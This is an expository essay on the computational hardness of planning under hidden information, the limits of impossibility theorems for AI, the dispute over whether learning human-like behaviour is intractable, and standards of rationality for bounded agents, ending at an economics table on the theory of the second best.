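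Two players take turns to set 100 switches in a fixed order. The first player wins if 400 conditions, such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 8 is off, or switch 20 is on", all end up true. Deciding whether the first player can win whatever the second player does is a standard PSPACE-complete problem for games of any size, and we can turn it into a POMDP. The agent takes the first player's turns, and coin tosses that it can see set the second player's switches. At the start, the process picks one of the 400 conditions at random and hides its choice. At the end, the agent gets a reward of 1 if that condition is true. Since the agent doesn't know which condition was picked, it can be certain of the reward only if it can win the game whatever the tosses.

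The state of this process only has to record which condition counts, how many switches have been set and whether the condition is already true, so there are about 80,000 states, even though the switches have $2^{100}$ possible settings. A fast method for POMDPs would therefore solve the game quickly, and with it every problem in PSPACE. The game would be easy if the agent could see which condition counted, because it would only have to make that one true.

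Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is less than the number of states. Leike and Hutter cite a later result that the problem remains PSPACE-complete even if no action changes the hidden state, as when a doctor only orders tests.

A planner might settle for the best policy that has a short description. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, this reduces the difficulty only from PSPACE-complete to NP^PP. PP is a class between NP and PSPACE that contains problems such as deciding whether more than half of an exponentially large set of outcomes are favourable. Even calculating the expected reward of a given small policy is PP-complete, so there may be no quick way to find out how good a short policy is.

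### Several agents with separate observations

Two robots pushing a box may share a goal but see different sides of the box. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) studied a model in which each agent acts on its own history of observations, but the states and rewards depend on what all the agents do. A planner who knows the whole model writes the agents' policies in advance, and the question is again whether some combination of policies earns at least $K$.

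For two or more agents, they proved that the problem is NEXP-complete, again when there are fewer steps than states. NEXP is like NP, except that the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Mathematicians have proved that NEXP differs from P, so no polynomial-time method can solve this problem. Solving it most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

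The proof uses the problem of deciding whether an $n \times n$ floor can be tiled with given types of square tile, under rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other. In the planning version, the process picks two squares of the floor at random and shows each agent only one of them. Each agent then names a type of tile. If the squares are the same, the tiles must match, and if the squares are neighbours, the tiles must obey the rules. The top left corner must have a prescribed tile. The agents lose a point if they break any of these conditions. They can be certain of losing no points only if their policies contain the same valid tiling of the whole floor.

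A floor with $2^{20}$ squares on each side has about $10^{12}$ squares, but the process can pick two of them with 80 coin tosses. If both agents saw both squares, they could name two tiles that fit together. When each agent sees only one square, the right tile for that square depends on the other agent's tile for the next square, which depends on the tile for the one after that. The planner therefore can't choose the best continuation for each history separately, as it could with a single agent.

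*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump in difficulty to the lack of a common *belief state*, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything an agent has seen. A single agent can always plan from its belief state, but two agents with different observations have different belief states. If a communication channel makes every observation public, the problem becomes an ordinary POMDP again. Goldman and Zilberstein's *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), however, finds that adding communication doesn't change the worst-case complexity of any class it considers. These results are compatible because being able to send messages doesn't guarantee that agents can share every observation without penalty. If messages carry a penalty, the planner also has to decide when each agent should send one.

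Planning is also difficult when agents have different goals, because there is no single total to maximise. The usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Finding one is PPAD-complete even in a two-player game with a single round. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding it in the hardest cases. It is easier to find a *correlated equilibrium*, in which the players follow recommendations from a common source and none gains by ignoring them. This takes only polynomial time in one-round games, but comparable problems in games with many rounds can still be PPAD-hard.

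### No deadline

With a fixed number of steps, there are finitely many plans, so an exhaustive search always finds the best one, however slowly. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis left open the case of POMDPs with no limit on the number of steps. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved that it is then undecidable whether some policy's expected reward exceeds a given threshold. This holds for total reward, discounted or not, and for average reward. They extend the result to approximate answers only for undiscounted rewards.

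*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that planning can be undecidable even when the agent makes no observations. Suppose a lock has two buttons and a few hidden states, and it moves between those states at random after each press. The planner must decide whether any sequence of presses, however long, opens the lock with a probability above one half. If such a sequence exists, the planner can find it by trying all sequences in order of length. Otherwise the search never ends, and no general rule can determine when to give up.

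The proof shows that a method for such locks would solve the halting problem. For any program, one can design a lock that opens with a probability above one half only if the presses spell out correct records of the program running until it halts. A lock with few states can check a long record because its probabilities can store any amount of information. Suppose a lock has two states, 0 and 1, and starts in state 0. Whenever someone presses a digit, the lock stays in its current state with probability one half and otherwise moves to the state with that digit. After the presses 1, 0, 1, the probability of state 1 is 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary. A longer sequence gives a longer binary fraction, which records every press.

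Without a deadline, planning can be undecidable even when there are few hidden states. Blondel and Canterini proved that several problems about such random machines remain undecidable even when the numbers of states and buttons are fixed. Limiting the agent's memory helps more. Whether an agent can reach a goal with a probability as close to 1 as desired is undecidable in general, but *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows that the problem becomes NP-complete if the agent may use only a small amount of memory.

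### What makes planning easier

The more heavily a planner discounts later rewards, the fewer steps it has to consider. Suppose each step's reward is at most 1 and the planner accepts an error of 0.1 in the total. If the discount factor is 0.5, so that a reward counts half as much for each step it is delayed, the planner has to look 5 steps ahead, compared with 44 steps if the factor is 0.9.

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) uses this to plan in fully observed worlds with any number of states, even infinitely many. Its planner needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. From the current state, the planner simulates each of the $k$ actions $C$ times. It does the same from every state it reaches, down to a depth of $H$ steps. Then it works backwards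 through this tree, averages the samples to estimate each action's value, and takes the action with the highest estimate. After taking that action, it replans from the new state.

The amount of computation is about $(kC)^H$, which doesn't depend on the number of states. The planner needs only the average value of the next states, and a modest sample can estimate that average even if it misses almost all of them. For the same reason, a poll of a thousand voters is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

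The number of samples, however, grows exponentially with the horizon. With 2 actions and 10 samples of each, looking 5 steps ahead takes about 3 million samples, and looking 10 steps ahead takes about $10^{13}$. A guarantee requires far more. For 2 actions, a discount factor of one half and a margin of 0.1, the formulas in Kearns and colleagues' theorem give a depth of 9 and about 27 million samples per action, or more than $10^{69}$ samples in total. This is an upper bound, and a practical version would use far fewer samples but give up the guarantee. Kearns and colleagues also prove, however, that exponential growth with the horizon is unavoidable without further assumptions. If only one of the $2^H$ paths through a tree of depth $H$ leads to a reward, a planner that has only a simulator may have to try nearly all of them.

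A planner that has the full tables can plan over long horizons with much less work. Working backwards through a million steps takes a million rounds, but *Solving H-horizon stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log H* (2019) describes a near-optimal method for which doubling the horizon adds only a fixed amount of work. The method applies when the agent sees the state and the rules stay the same over time.

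Planning over a short horizon is easier when there are few hidden variables. If the only hidden fact is whether a patient has a certain disease, the belief state is a single probability. A planner can round it to the nearest percent and work backwards over 101 values, using a finer grid if the rounding errors add up too much. With ten hidden yes-or-no facts, a belief state assigns a probability to each of 1,024 hidden states. Even if these probabilities are rounded to whole percents, there are more than $10^{100}$ possible belief states.

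Splitting a problem into independent sub-problems reduces computation the most. Ten machines with 10 states each have $10^{10}$ joint states, but if no machine affects another and their rewards add up, a planner can solve ten problems with 10 states each. Independence also helps when different agents run the machines. Goldman and Zilberstein show that some problems fall below NEXP if no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they observe, and they give polynomial-time methods for some classes in which the agents have to reach particular goals. But if the machines share even one constraint, such as a power supply that can run only three at a time, the planner can no longer treat the ten problems separately.

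## What an impossibility theorem rules out and what it leaves open

From theorems like those on prediction and planning, some people conclude that nobody can build a rational agent. For planning, the argument has two premises:

1. No program solves every instance of the planning problem exactly and quickly.
2. A rational agent would have to do so.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first has been proved for several kinds of planning, though most of these proofs assume that P differs from PSPACE. The second is doubtful, because hardly any job that people would give an agent requires all of this at once.

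A hardness theorem covers every program for its task, not only idealised algorithms. That includes neural networks and methods that nobody has invented yet. The task itself is idealised, because a program must answer every instance exactly and with certainty, within a time limit, and may never answer "I don't know". Even an ordinary program may fall outside the theorem if it doesn't have to meet all of these requirements.

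Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that designers have to trade optimality against efficiency. That conclusion is about the right strength. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an opinion piece on an investment firm's blog, goes further. He argues that intractable problems surround any superintelligent AI, however clever it is, and that people could build safeguards out of such problems, as cryptographers do. Whether those safeguards would hold depends on which requirements the AI system can do without.

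### Dropping one demand at a time

The proof of the halting theorem doesn't apply to a checker that may answer "I don't know", because that answer makes no prediction for the program D to contradict. Programmers use such checkers to prove, for example, that a device driver will always return control to the operating system. A checker that always answers "I don't know" never makes a mistake, but a useful checker has to give definite answers about most of the programs people want to run, and the theorem leaves open how often it can.

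A designer who gives up certainty can settle for a program that is right on 99 percent of inputs, or for one that tosses coins and has a 99 percent chance of being right on each input. Coin tosses don't help with the halting problem. If a coin-tossing program always stopped and had a 99 percent chance of being right on each input, we could simulate all its possible tosses and take the majority answer, which would always be correct. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) concludes that undecidability and related limits on proof rule out 100 percent guarantees of security. A 99 percent guarantee can still be possible if it means being right on 99 percent of inputs, but not if it has to hold for each input.

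Random choices help with some other problems. Suppose we want to estimate the volume of a convex shape in many dimensions and can only ask whether a given point lies inside it. Without random choices, even a rough estimate takes exponentially many questions. A random walk through the shape gives an estimate within 1 percent in polynomial time, with a small chance of failure. Most specialists expect no such gain for NP-hard problems.

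Accepting a slightly worse answer makes some NP-hard problems much easier but hardly helps with others. Two of Adams's examples are packing a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items and finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. A polynomial-time method can pack the bag to within 1 percent of the best value, or any other fixed margin. For a tour of 1.9 million towns and cities around the world, Keld Helsgaun's program found a route at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest one. A harmful AI system, like a delivery company, would have little use for that last 0.05 percent. In contrast, finding the largest group of party guests who all know one another is NP-hard even if we would accept a group one-hundredth that size.

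Engineers also give up exactness when they train neural networks. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) cites a theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that, for a network with two hidden units and one output unit, it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights classify every example in a given set correctly. Yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of weights. They accept some errors, and they can use a larger network if a small one learns badly. The paper still draws a practical lesson from the theorem, which is that engineers shouldn't expect training to find good weights just because they exist.

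Even exponential time is sometimes acceptable. At a billion salads a second, trying every combination of 100 ingredients would take about 40 trillion years, because the work grows as $2^n$. Finding the largest set of points in a network with no link between any two of them is also NP-hard and also called intractable, but the best known methods take roughly $1.2^n$ steps. For 100 points that is about 83 million steps, which take less than a tenth of a second at the same speed.

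None of these concessions helps if the information is missing. Brcic and Yampolskiy list a separate class of theorems about systems that differ internally but produce identical data, so no amount of data or computation can distinguish them.

### Solvers and chess programs

Programs that solve SAT, the NP-complete problem of meeting a set of logical conditions, mostly don't try to be fast on every instance. A typical solver guesses one choice, works out what follows, and guesses again until it finds a solution or a contradiction. For example, a solver drawing up a conference timetable might put talk A at nine, which forces talk B to ten and talk C to eleven, but the speaker for C has to leave at 10:30. The solver traces the clash back to two of its guesses, records that they can't both hold, and never again tries a timetable that contains both. With 1,000 yes-or-no choices, one such record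 eliminates a quarter of the $2^{1000}$ combinations.

Engineers use these solvers to check computer chips and software, and routinely solve problems with millions of variables. The same solvers fail on other problems a small fraction of that size. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the kind of reasoning they use takes exponentially many steps to show that $n+1$ pigeons don't fit into $n$ holes, one to a hole. Code-breaking can also be written as a SAT problem, but solvers can't break modern codes that way. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances in computing now provide most of the benefits that a fast method for NP problems would bring, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. The success with chips is therefore evidence about the formulas that chip designers produce, but only weak evidence about SAT in general.

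Chess programs give up exact evaluation and any guarantee of the best move. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess on an $n \times n$ board is EXP-complete, so perfect play requires exponential time as the board grows. The theorem doesn't apply to the ordinary board, whose size is fixed, but that board still allows more than $10^{44}$ positions. Chess programs look some moves ahead, estimate which side stands better in the positions they reach, and choose a move accordingly. This has been enough to beat the best human players since the late 1990s.

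Chess programs can beat people without playing perfectly, and nobody knows how close to perfect they are or whether White can force a win from the starting position. Complete tables of perfect play exist only for positions with at most seven pieces, including kings. Chess also suits programs unusually well because both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can play millions of practice games at no risk. A doctor or a rescue robot has none of these advantages, so success at chess can't show that good approximate planning is possible for them.

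### Typical inputs and small quantities

Computer scientists have two main ways to study what happens when a method doesn't have to be fast on every input.

*Average-case analysis* assigns a probability to each input and measures the average running time. Suppose a method takes $n^2$ steps on every input of size $n$ except one in $2^n$, where it takes $2^n$ steps. For $n = 30$, the worst case is about a billion steps, but if all inputs are equally likely, the average is about 901 steps.

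The average difficulty of a problem depends on where its inputs come from. Suppose there are 1,000 switches and a set of random conditions on three switches each, like those in the game used to prove that POMDPs are hard. If there are many fewer than about 4,270 conditions, some setting of the switches almost certainly meets them all, and if there are many more, almost certainly none does. Solvers take longest when the number of conditions is near 4,270. A small change in the source of the inputs can therefore make an easy problem hard, and an opponent who knows the solver's method can choose hard inputs.

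Cryptographers need problems that are hard on average, because a code is useless if an attacker can break it for most keys. This is a stronger requirement than NP-hardness, and nobody has shown that such problems must exist if P differs from NP. It also limits Adams's comparison, because cryptographers choose problems that are hard in almost every instance, while the problems an AI system faces in chemistry or logistics are not chosen for their hardness.

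*Fixed-parameter analysis* looks for a quantity that makes the problem easy when it is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in at most

$$f(k)\cdot n^{c}$$

steps, where $n$ is the size of the input, $k$ is the chosen quantity, $c$ is a constant, and $f$ may grow as fast as it likes. The exponential part of the work then depends on $k$ alone.

One example is finding a small set of points that touches every link in a network. Suppose the network has 10,000 points and we want to know whether 10 of them are enough. Trying every set of 10 would take about $3 \times 10^{33}$ checks. A faster method is to pick any link that isn't yet touched. One of its two ends must be in the set, so we try each end and repeat with another untouched link. Each branch ends after at most 10 choices, so there are at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, branches to explore. If 100 points are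 allowed, there may be $2^{100}$ branches, which is too many to explore.

*Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* shows that one formal version of reasoning about other minds is PSPACE-complete and stays intractable even when beliefs are nested only a few levels deep. This is counterintuitive, because people find nested thoughts such as "she believes that I believe that she knows" hard to follow, which suggests that limiting the levels would make the problem tractable. The paper relies on the *tractable cognition thesis*, the view that people can have only those mental capacities that their limited brains can exercise in a realistic time. If that is right and people do reason well about each other, then something other than a small number of levels must make everyday situations easier than the general problem.

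### Real computers are finite

As with halting, one can object that real machines are finite. Hardness theorems concern inputs of unlimited size, but a real agent can meet only finitely many different inputs, so a program could store all the answers in a table. The theorems would then not apply to real agents.

The table is no help in practice. If each input is 100 yes-or-no facts, the table needs $2^{100}$ rows. At one byte per row, it would take millions of times the storage that exists on Earth, and somebody would still have to work out the answers. Knowing that a search would eventually end doesn't help an agent that can't finish it in the lifetime of the universe.

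*10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mainly concern the limiting behaviour of deterministic, fully general solutions. The objection is partly right. A result about how running time grows is compatible with a method that is fast on every input up to a trillion bits and slow afterwards, so showing that a particular input size is out of reach requires a numerical bound for that size.

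Some hardness theorems give concrete bounds for inputs of limited size. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved in 2002 that any circuit that correctly decides all statements of up to 610 symbols in a certain simple logical language needs at least $10^{125}$ gates. Even if each gate were the size of a proton, the circuit wouldn't fit in the known universe. This result concerns a finite task and a finite machine, and doesn't depend on whether P differs from NP, but it applies only to circuits that are right about every such statement. Many hardness theorems also extend beyond deterministic programs to those that make random choices.

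### When approximation is hard too

Approximation is also hard for some of the problems that matter most to an agent, so the popular reply to hardness theorems, that real agents approximate, does not always answer them. One such problem is inference, working out how probable a hypothesis is given what one has observed. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating such a probability is NP-hard even when an error of almost one half is allowed.

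A fast method for roughly estimating conditional probabilities would also solve SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a group of on/off switches meets a list of conditions. Suppose a machine tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the machine sets 20 switches at random and lights a lamp if the setting meets the conditions. If it lands tails, the machine tosses 40 more coins and lights the lamp only if they all land heads. We see the lamp lit and want the probability that the first toss was heads. If no setting meets the conditions, that probability is 0. If at least one does, the lamp is at least a million times as likely to light after heads as after tails, so the probability is at least 0.999999. We could therefore tell whether the conditions can be met from an estimate that is off by as much as 0.49. With 20 switches we could instead try every setting, but the same construction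 works for any number of switches.

The difficulty arises because we reason backwards from a rare event. We can easily estimate how often the lamp lights, since 10,000 simulated runs will usually give the frequency to within a percentage point. But when only one setting meets the conditions, the lamp lights about once in two million runs, so we would need at least that many runs to learn much about the cases in which it lights. Doctors and accident investigators often have to reason from rare events, so a designer can't assume that an agent will avoid the hard cases.

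Planning with hidden information can be just as hard to approximate. Christopher Lusena, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk showed in 2001 that, for several kinds of POMDP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best one unless complexity classes that most specialists believe are distinct are equal.

A variant of the earlier switch game shows how such a result arises. The agent now sets all 100 switches itself, without any feedback, and wins a round if its setting meets one condition picked at random from the 400. It can win every round if some setting meets all 400 conditions; otherwise, its probability of winning each round is at most 399/400. The agent plays 4,000 rounds and receives a reward of 1 only if it wins them all. The best expected reward is therefore 1 if such a setting exists, and at most $(399/400)^{4000}$, or about 1/22,000, if not.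 A planner that guaranteed even a thousandth of the best reward would thus reveal whether any setting meets all 400 conditions.

In *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011), Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argue that an intractable model of the mind can't be defended just by saying that the brain approximates it, because the approximation may be intractable too. Some cognitive scientists had defended their models this way. Kwisthout and colleagues recommend looking for restrictions on the inputs that make the computation tractable, then checking whether those restrictions hold in real life.

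An impossibility theorem is a strong argument against a claim that a method is guaranteed to work. It has less force against the narrower claim that a method works on the inputs it has met so far, which is what users of SAT solvers claim. Test results can support this narrower claim, but the method may fail, possibly without warning, when the inputs change.

### The dispute over learning to be human-like

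*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that building a human-like mind by machine learning is intractable. Its theorem is a hard test for the replies above because it holds even without most of the demands.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw examples of situations paired with what people do in them. The examples contain no errors or bias. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that don't exist yet, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist and to fit in the available memory. Ingenia only has to find, with some modest probability, a program $A$ whose behaviour is suitable slightly more often than chance:

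$$P(A \text{ behaves suitably}) \ge c + \epsilon(n).$$

Each situation takes $n$ bits to describe and is drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of situations and human behaviours. Chance, $c$, is the share of all possible behaviours that suit a situation, so if 100 of 1,000 behaviours suit each situation, $c$ is 10 percent. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than one over some polynomial in $n$.

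The proof is a reduction from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. We receive random examples, each a string of bits labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short, fast program always predicts the label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. We are promised that one of these is true. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, we could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that beat chance would show that the first case holds, and repeated failure would point to the second. Since no fast method can tell the cases apart (on the usual assumptions), Ingenia can't have a fast learning method.

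Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that claims that human-level AI is inevitable are false, and that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in exponentially many situations. They add that impressive performance doesn't contradict this, because rigorous tests keep exposing the differences.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) replies that the proof uses $\mathcal{D}$ in two senses. At first, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it is any distribution that a program can sample from in polynomial time. The proof shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is such a distribution. Similarly, SAT is NP-complete, but a particular SAT problem may be easy, for example because each condition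 has only two alternatives.

Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in the ImageNet collection". The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have learned to do it. The proof would also apply to learning to tell whether an image is brighter than a given level, a trivial task.

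Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that their idealisations make Ingenia's task easier than the real one, so that its difficulty is a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI. The bound doesn't follow because, as Guerzhoy points out, they made the task easier in some respects but may have made it harder by requiring a method that copes with arbitrary distributions.

The low standard of success makes this problem worse. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 behaviours suit each situation, and that saying nothing is suitable in 15 percent of situations. A program that always says nothing then beats chance by five percentage points. Human behaviour has many such regularities, so a one-line program can meet the theorem's standard. The distributions that make the theorem true are those whose labels no fast learner can distinguish from coin tosses. Van Rooij and colleagues could raise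 the standard, but they would then need a new argument that human behaviour is hard to learn to the higher standard.

A defender could rightly say that Ingenia doesn't know the human distribution in advance, so the learning method has to be ready for many candidates. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because if the human distribution were the only one that counted, a "method" that ignored the data and printed the right program would solve the problem instantly, even though nobody knows what to print. The dispute is therefore about how wide the range of candidates has to be. Engineers already know that images have edges and sentences have grammar, and they build methods that favour such patterns, a preference called an *inductive bias*. Guerzhoy argues that a proof of intractability would have to show that no feasible bias is good enough for human behaviour.

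A learner needs some bias to do better than chance on inputs it hasn't seen. Suppose an unknown rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of eight inputs, and a learner has seen seven of the answers. Two rules fit those answers, one for each possible answer to the eighth, so if all rules are equally likely, every learner has an even chance of getting the eighth right. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses this kind of result to argue that no notion of general learning is independent of the distribution of tasks. That counts against any claim to have built a learner for every possible task, but people aren't such learners either.

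Another defence is that people can follow any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes every hard function. Guerzhoy replies that people mostly follow known algorithms, whose code may be in the training data, and that the intermediate steps they write down may make learning easier. If we remove the steps and keep only messages encrypted with a secret key, neither a machine nor another person can learn to predict the output.

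Guerzhoy is right about the logic of the proof, but he doesn't claim that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. Since the exchange, cognitive scientists have continued to cite the theorem as established, while critics have continued to cite its proof as flawed.

### Questions to ask of such a theorem

- What exactly must the program do, and does the agent's job require all of it?
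- Does the theorem concern the worst input, a typical input, or the inputs this agent will meet?
- Does it still hold if the program may approximate, toss coins, or answer "I don't know"?
- Does it depend on an unproved assumption, such as that P differs from NP?
- At what size of input does the problem become too hard in practice?
- If we replace the subject of the theorem with a task that machines already do well, does the proof still go through?

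## Whether a standard that no agent can meet still applies

Suppose an agent is given the text of a program and can choose one of two tickets. One is worth \$1 if the program halts, and the other is worth \$1 if it runs forever. One of the tickets is always the better choice, even though it may be impossible to confirm that the second has won. An agent that chose the better ticket for every program would decide the halting problem, because anyone could find out whether a program halts by offering the agent the bet and seeing which ticket it chose. So no agent that is itself a program can always choose the better ticket.

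A weaker standard would require only that the agent's probabilities obey the axioms of probability and that it bet according to them. The agent would still have to be certain of every logical truth. If a program halts, a finite calculation proves it, so the agent would have to be certain that the program halts. *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* points out that no computable function gives every tautology a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0, which is true if "tautology" covers everything that the axioms of arithmetic prove.

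Without arithmetic, an agent can obey the axioms with very little computation. Given 100 switches that it can't see, it could arbitrarily pick one setting for all of them and be certain of everything that is true under that setting. Its probabilities would be consistent, though it would have no evidence for them. The computation becomes hard if the agent has to give every possible setting some probability. It must then give a list of conditions a probability above zero exactly when some setting meets them all, and deciding whether one does is SAT.

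### From "cannot" to "need not"

Many people feel that a standard nobody can meet must be the wrong standard. The argument for this is short:

1. If an agent ought to meet a standard, then it can meet it.
2. No agent can always take the better side of a halting bet.
3. So it is false that any agent ought to do so.

The argument works only if "can" has the same meaning in both premises. In a weak sense, an agent can take the better side of any halting bet, since it only has to pick a ticket, just as a burglar who doesn't know the combination can open a safe by happening to dial the right numbers. The agent can even get any finite list of bets right, because a program could have the answers written into it. In this weak sense, only getting the whole infinite series of bets right is impossible, so the argument doesn't excuse a wrong choice on any one of them.

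The principle that "ought" implies "can" excuses single mistakes only if "can" means that the agent is able to find the better option by some method it has, and not by luck. In this strong sense, the principle is plausible when "ought" expresses a demand or a ground for blame, because it is pointless to order someone to do what they have no way of doing, and unfair to blame them for failing. But it isn't plausible for every judgement that something went wrong. For example, a teacher marks a wrong sum as wrong even if the pupil had no time to check it.

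Theorems about computation can't settle which sense of "can" matters in "ought implies can". Besch (2011), in *Factualism, Normativism and the Bounds of Normativity*, argues that applying this principle always involves normative considerations as well as facts and logic. Commentators on human rationality have mostly found the argument from bounded rationality unconvincing as a defence of people who reason badly in psychologists' experiments, according to *Reconsidering the normative argument from bounded rationality*. That paper instead interprets the argument as a claim about *adaptive rationality*, roughly the idea that a way of reasoning may suit a limited agent in its surroundings. This version is more promising, but its defender has to show that the reasoning serves the agent well.

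### Standards for limited reasoners

In his 1967 paper *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, Ian Hacking proposed a weaker version of the probability axioms. Under the ordinary axioms, something is possible unless logic rules it out. Hacking counted it as possible for a person unless that person knows it to be false, and he didn't assume that people know everything that follows from what they know. Someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of pi may therefore give each of the ten candidates a probability of 10 percent, but must revise those probabilities after calculating it.

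The usual argument for the axioms is that someone who violates them would accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that the person considers fair but that together lose money whatever happens. This argument supports Hacking's version about as well. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can win money from someone who hasn't, but so can a bookmaker who has already seen how a coin landed, and nobody would call the person who lost the coin bet irrational.

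However, a person who never draws conclusions can meet Hacking's standard too easily, because they know of few impossibilities and so have few axioms to violate. A further standard is needed for how much an agent should work out, and Christopher Cherniak suggested one in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). Under his standard, an agent has to make some, but not all, of the sound inferences that seem useful given its beliefs and desires, and remove some of the inconsistencies that arise. He pointed out that checking 138 independent beliefs for consistency with a truth table would take longer than the universe has existed, even if each line took only as long as light takes to cross a proton.

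A SAT solver might check beliefs for consistency while skipping nearly all the lines of the truth table, but probably not in every case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that some epistemologists have concluded that complete consistency is the wrong standard for people. Cherniak's replacement, which requires an agent to make some inferences, is vague because it doesn't say how many. Thorstad's *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* responds to critics who find theories of bounded rationality too dependent on context or convention.

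Gilbert Harman made a different objection in *Change in View* (1986). Logic describes which statements follow from which, whereas reasoning changes beliefs, so the laws of logic aren't instructions for reasoning. Suppose you believe that a shop is open and that its lights are on whenever it is open, but then you see dark windows and come to believe that the lights are off. These three beliefs can't all be true, but logic doesn't determine which one you should give up. It also isn't true that you should believe everything that follows from your beliefs. "The shop is closed" implies "the shop is closed or it is snowing in Oslo", and beliefs have endless consequences like this that nobody has any reason to think about.

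### Judging an agent and advising it

In *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), David Christensen argues that degrees of belief should ideally obey the axioms of probability, even though no one can reach that ideal. Talbott's review (2005) places the book in a tradition, going back to Aristotle, that takes the laws of logic as the model for rational constraints on belief. Christensen departs from that tradition in part, because he doesn't require a person's all-or-nothing beliefs to be consistent. An author may believe every statement in her book and also reasonably believe that the book contains a mistake. Christensen treats the probabilistic ideal as a standard for evaluating beliefs, and someone can fall short of it without deserving blame. In the same way, an engineer can rank engines by how much of their heat they turn into work, although no engine converts all of it.

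Harman and Christensen disagree much less than they seem to once we distinguish evaluating an agent from guiding it. Harman denies that logic determines what a person should do next, but Christensen's view doesn't depend on that claim.

*Inquiry Under Bounds* (Thorstad 2024) instead evaluates how an agent makes up its mind, following Herbert Simon, who wanted theories of rationality to address how we should determine what to believe or prefer. In his Brains Blog summary, *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, Thorstad defines an inquiry as right if it promotes the most value, measured, for example, by expected value given the agent's total evidence. It is rational if the agent also carries it out for the reasons that make it right. He keeps this evaluation strictly separate from that of the resulting belief. Suppose the agent in the halting bet can run the program for a second for free, and a longer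 run costs \$2. With only \$1 at stake, it should run the program for a second and then guess. The inquiry is rational even if the guess turns out to be poor.

This separation helps with what Thorstad, in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, calls the problem of rational irrationality, in which good deliberation seems to lead a limited agent to act irrationally. But an agent may not always be able to meet his standard either. Finding the most valuable inquiry may be harder than answering the original question, and an agent that tries to find it first faces the same problem one level up. Bounded optimality is one attempt to avoid this by evaluating whole programs instead.

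Some disagreements remain even when people are only evaluating an agent, not advising it. Most people would give an unproven mathematical theorem a probability of about one half, and *Settling the Unsettled*, which discusses Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts*, asks whether this is irrational. It is acceptable by Hacking's standard but falls short of Christensen's ideal. Hacking's standard doesn't rank someone who has calculated a digit of pi above someone who hasn't bothered, since both may be consistent with what they know. Christensen's ideal does, but it also ranks a person who is certain of the right digit for no reason above a careful person who gives that digit a probability of 10 percent.

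Thorstad also disagrees with the Standard Picture, which the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2024) describes as the view that rationality consists entirely of consistency and coherence. If he is right, one agent could be less coherent than another and still reason better. For anyone who accepts the ideal, this raises the practical question of whether an agent that can't reach it improves by getting closer.

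### Removing one flaw

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the *theorem of the second best*. If an optimum requires several conditions and we can't meet one of them, the best we can do will generally involve departing from the others too.

For example, a product costs \$2 a ton to make, and each ton does \$3 of damage to a river. Buyers will take $Q$ tons at a price of $10 - Q$ dollars. The total benefit to everyone, after subtracting costs and damage, is $5Q - Q^2/2$. The market has two flaws. A single firm controls it, and the firm doesn't pay for the damage.

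| Situation | Tons made | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no pollution tax | 4 | \$12.00 |
| Competition, no pollution tax | 8 | \$8.00 |
| Monopoly, tax of \$3 a ton | 2.5 | \$9.38 |
| Competition, tax of \$3 a ton | 5 | \$12.50 |

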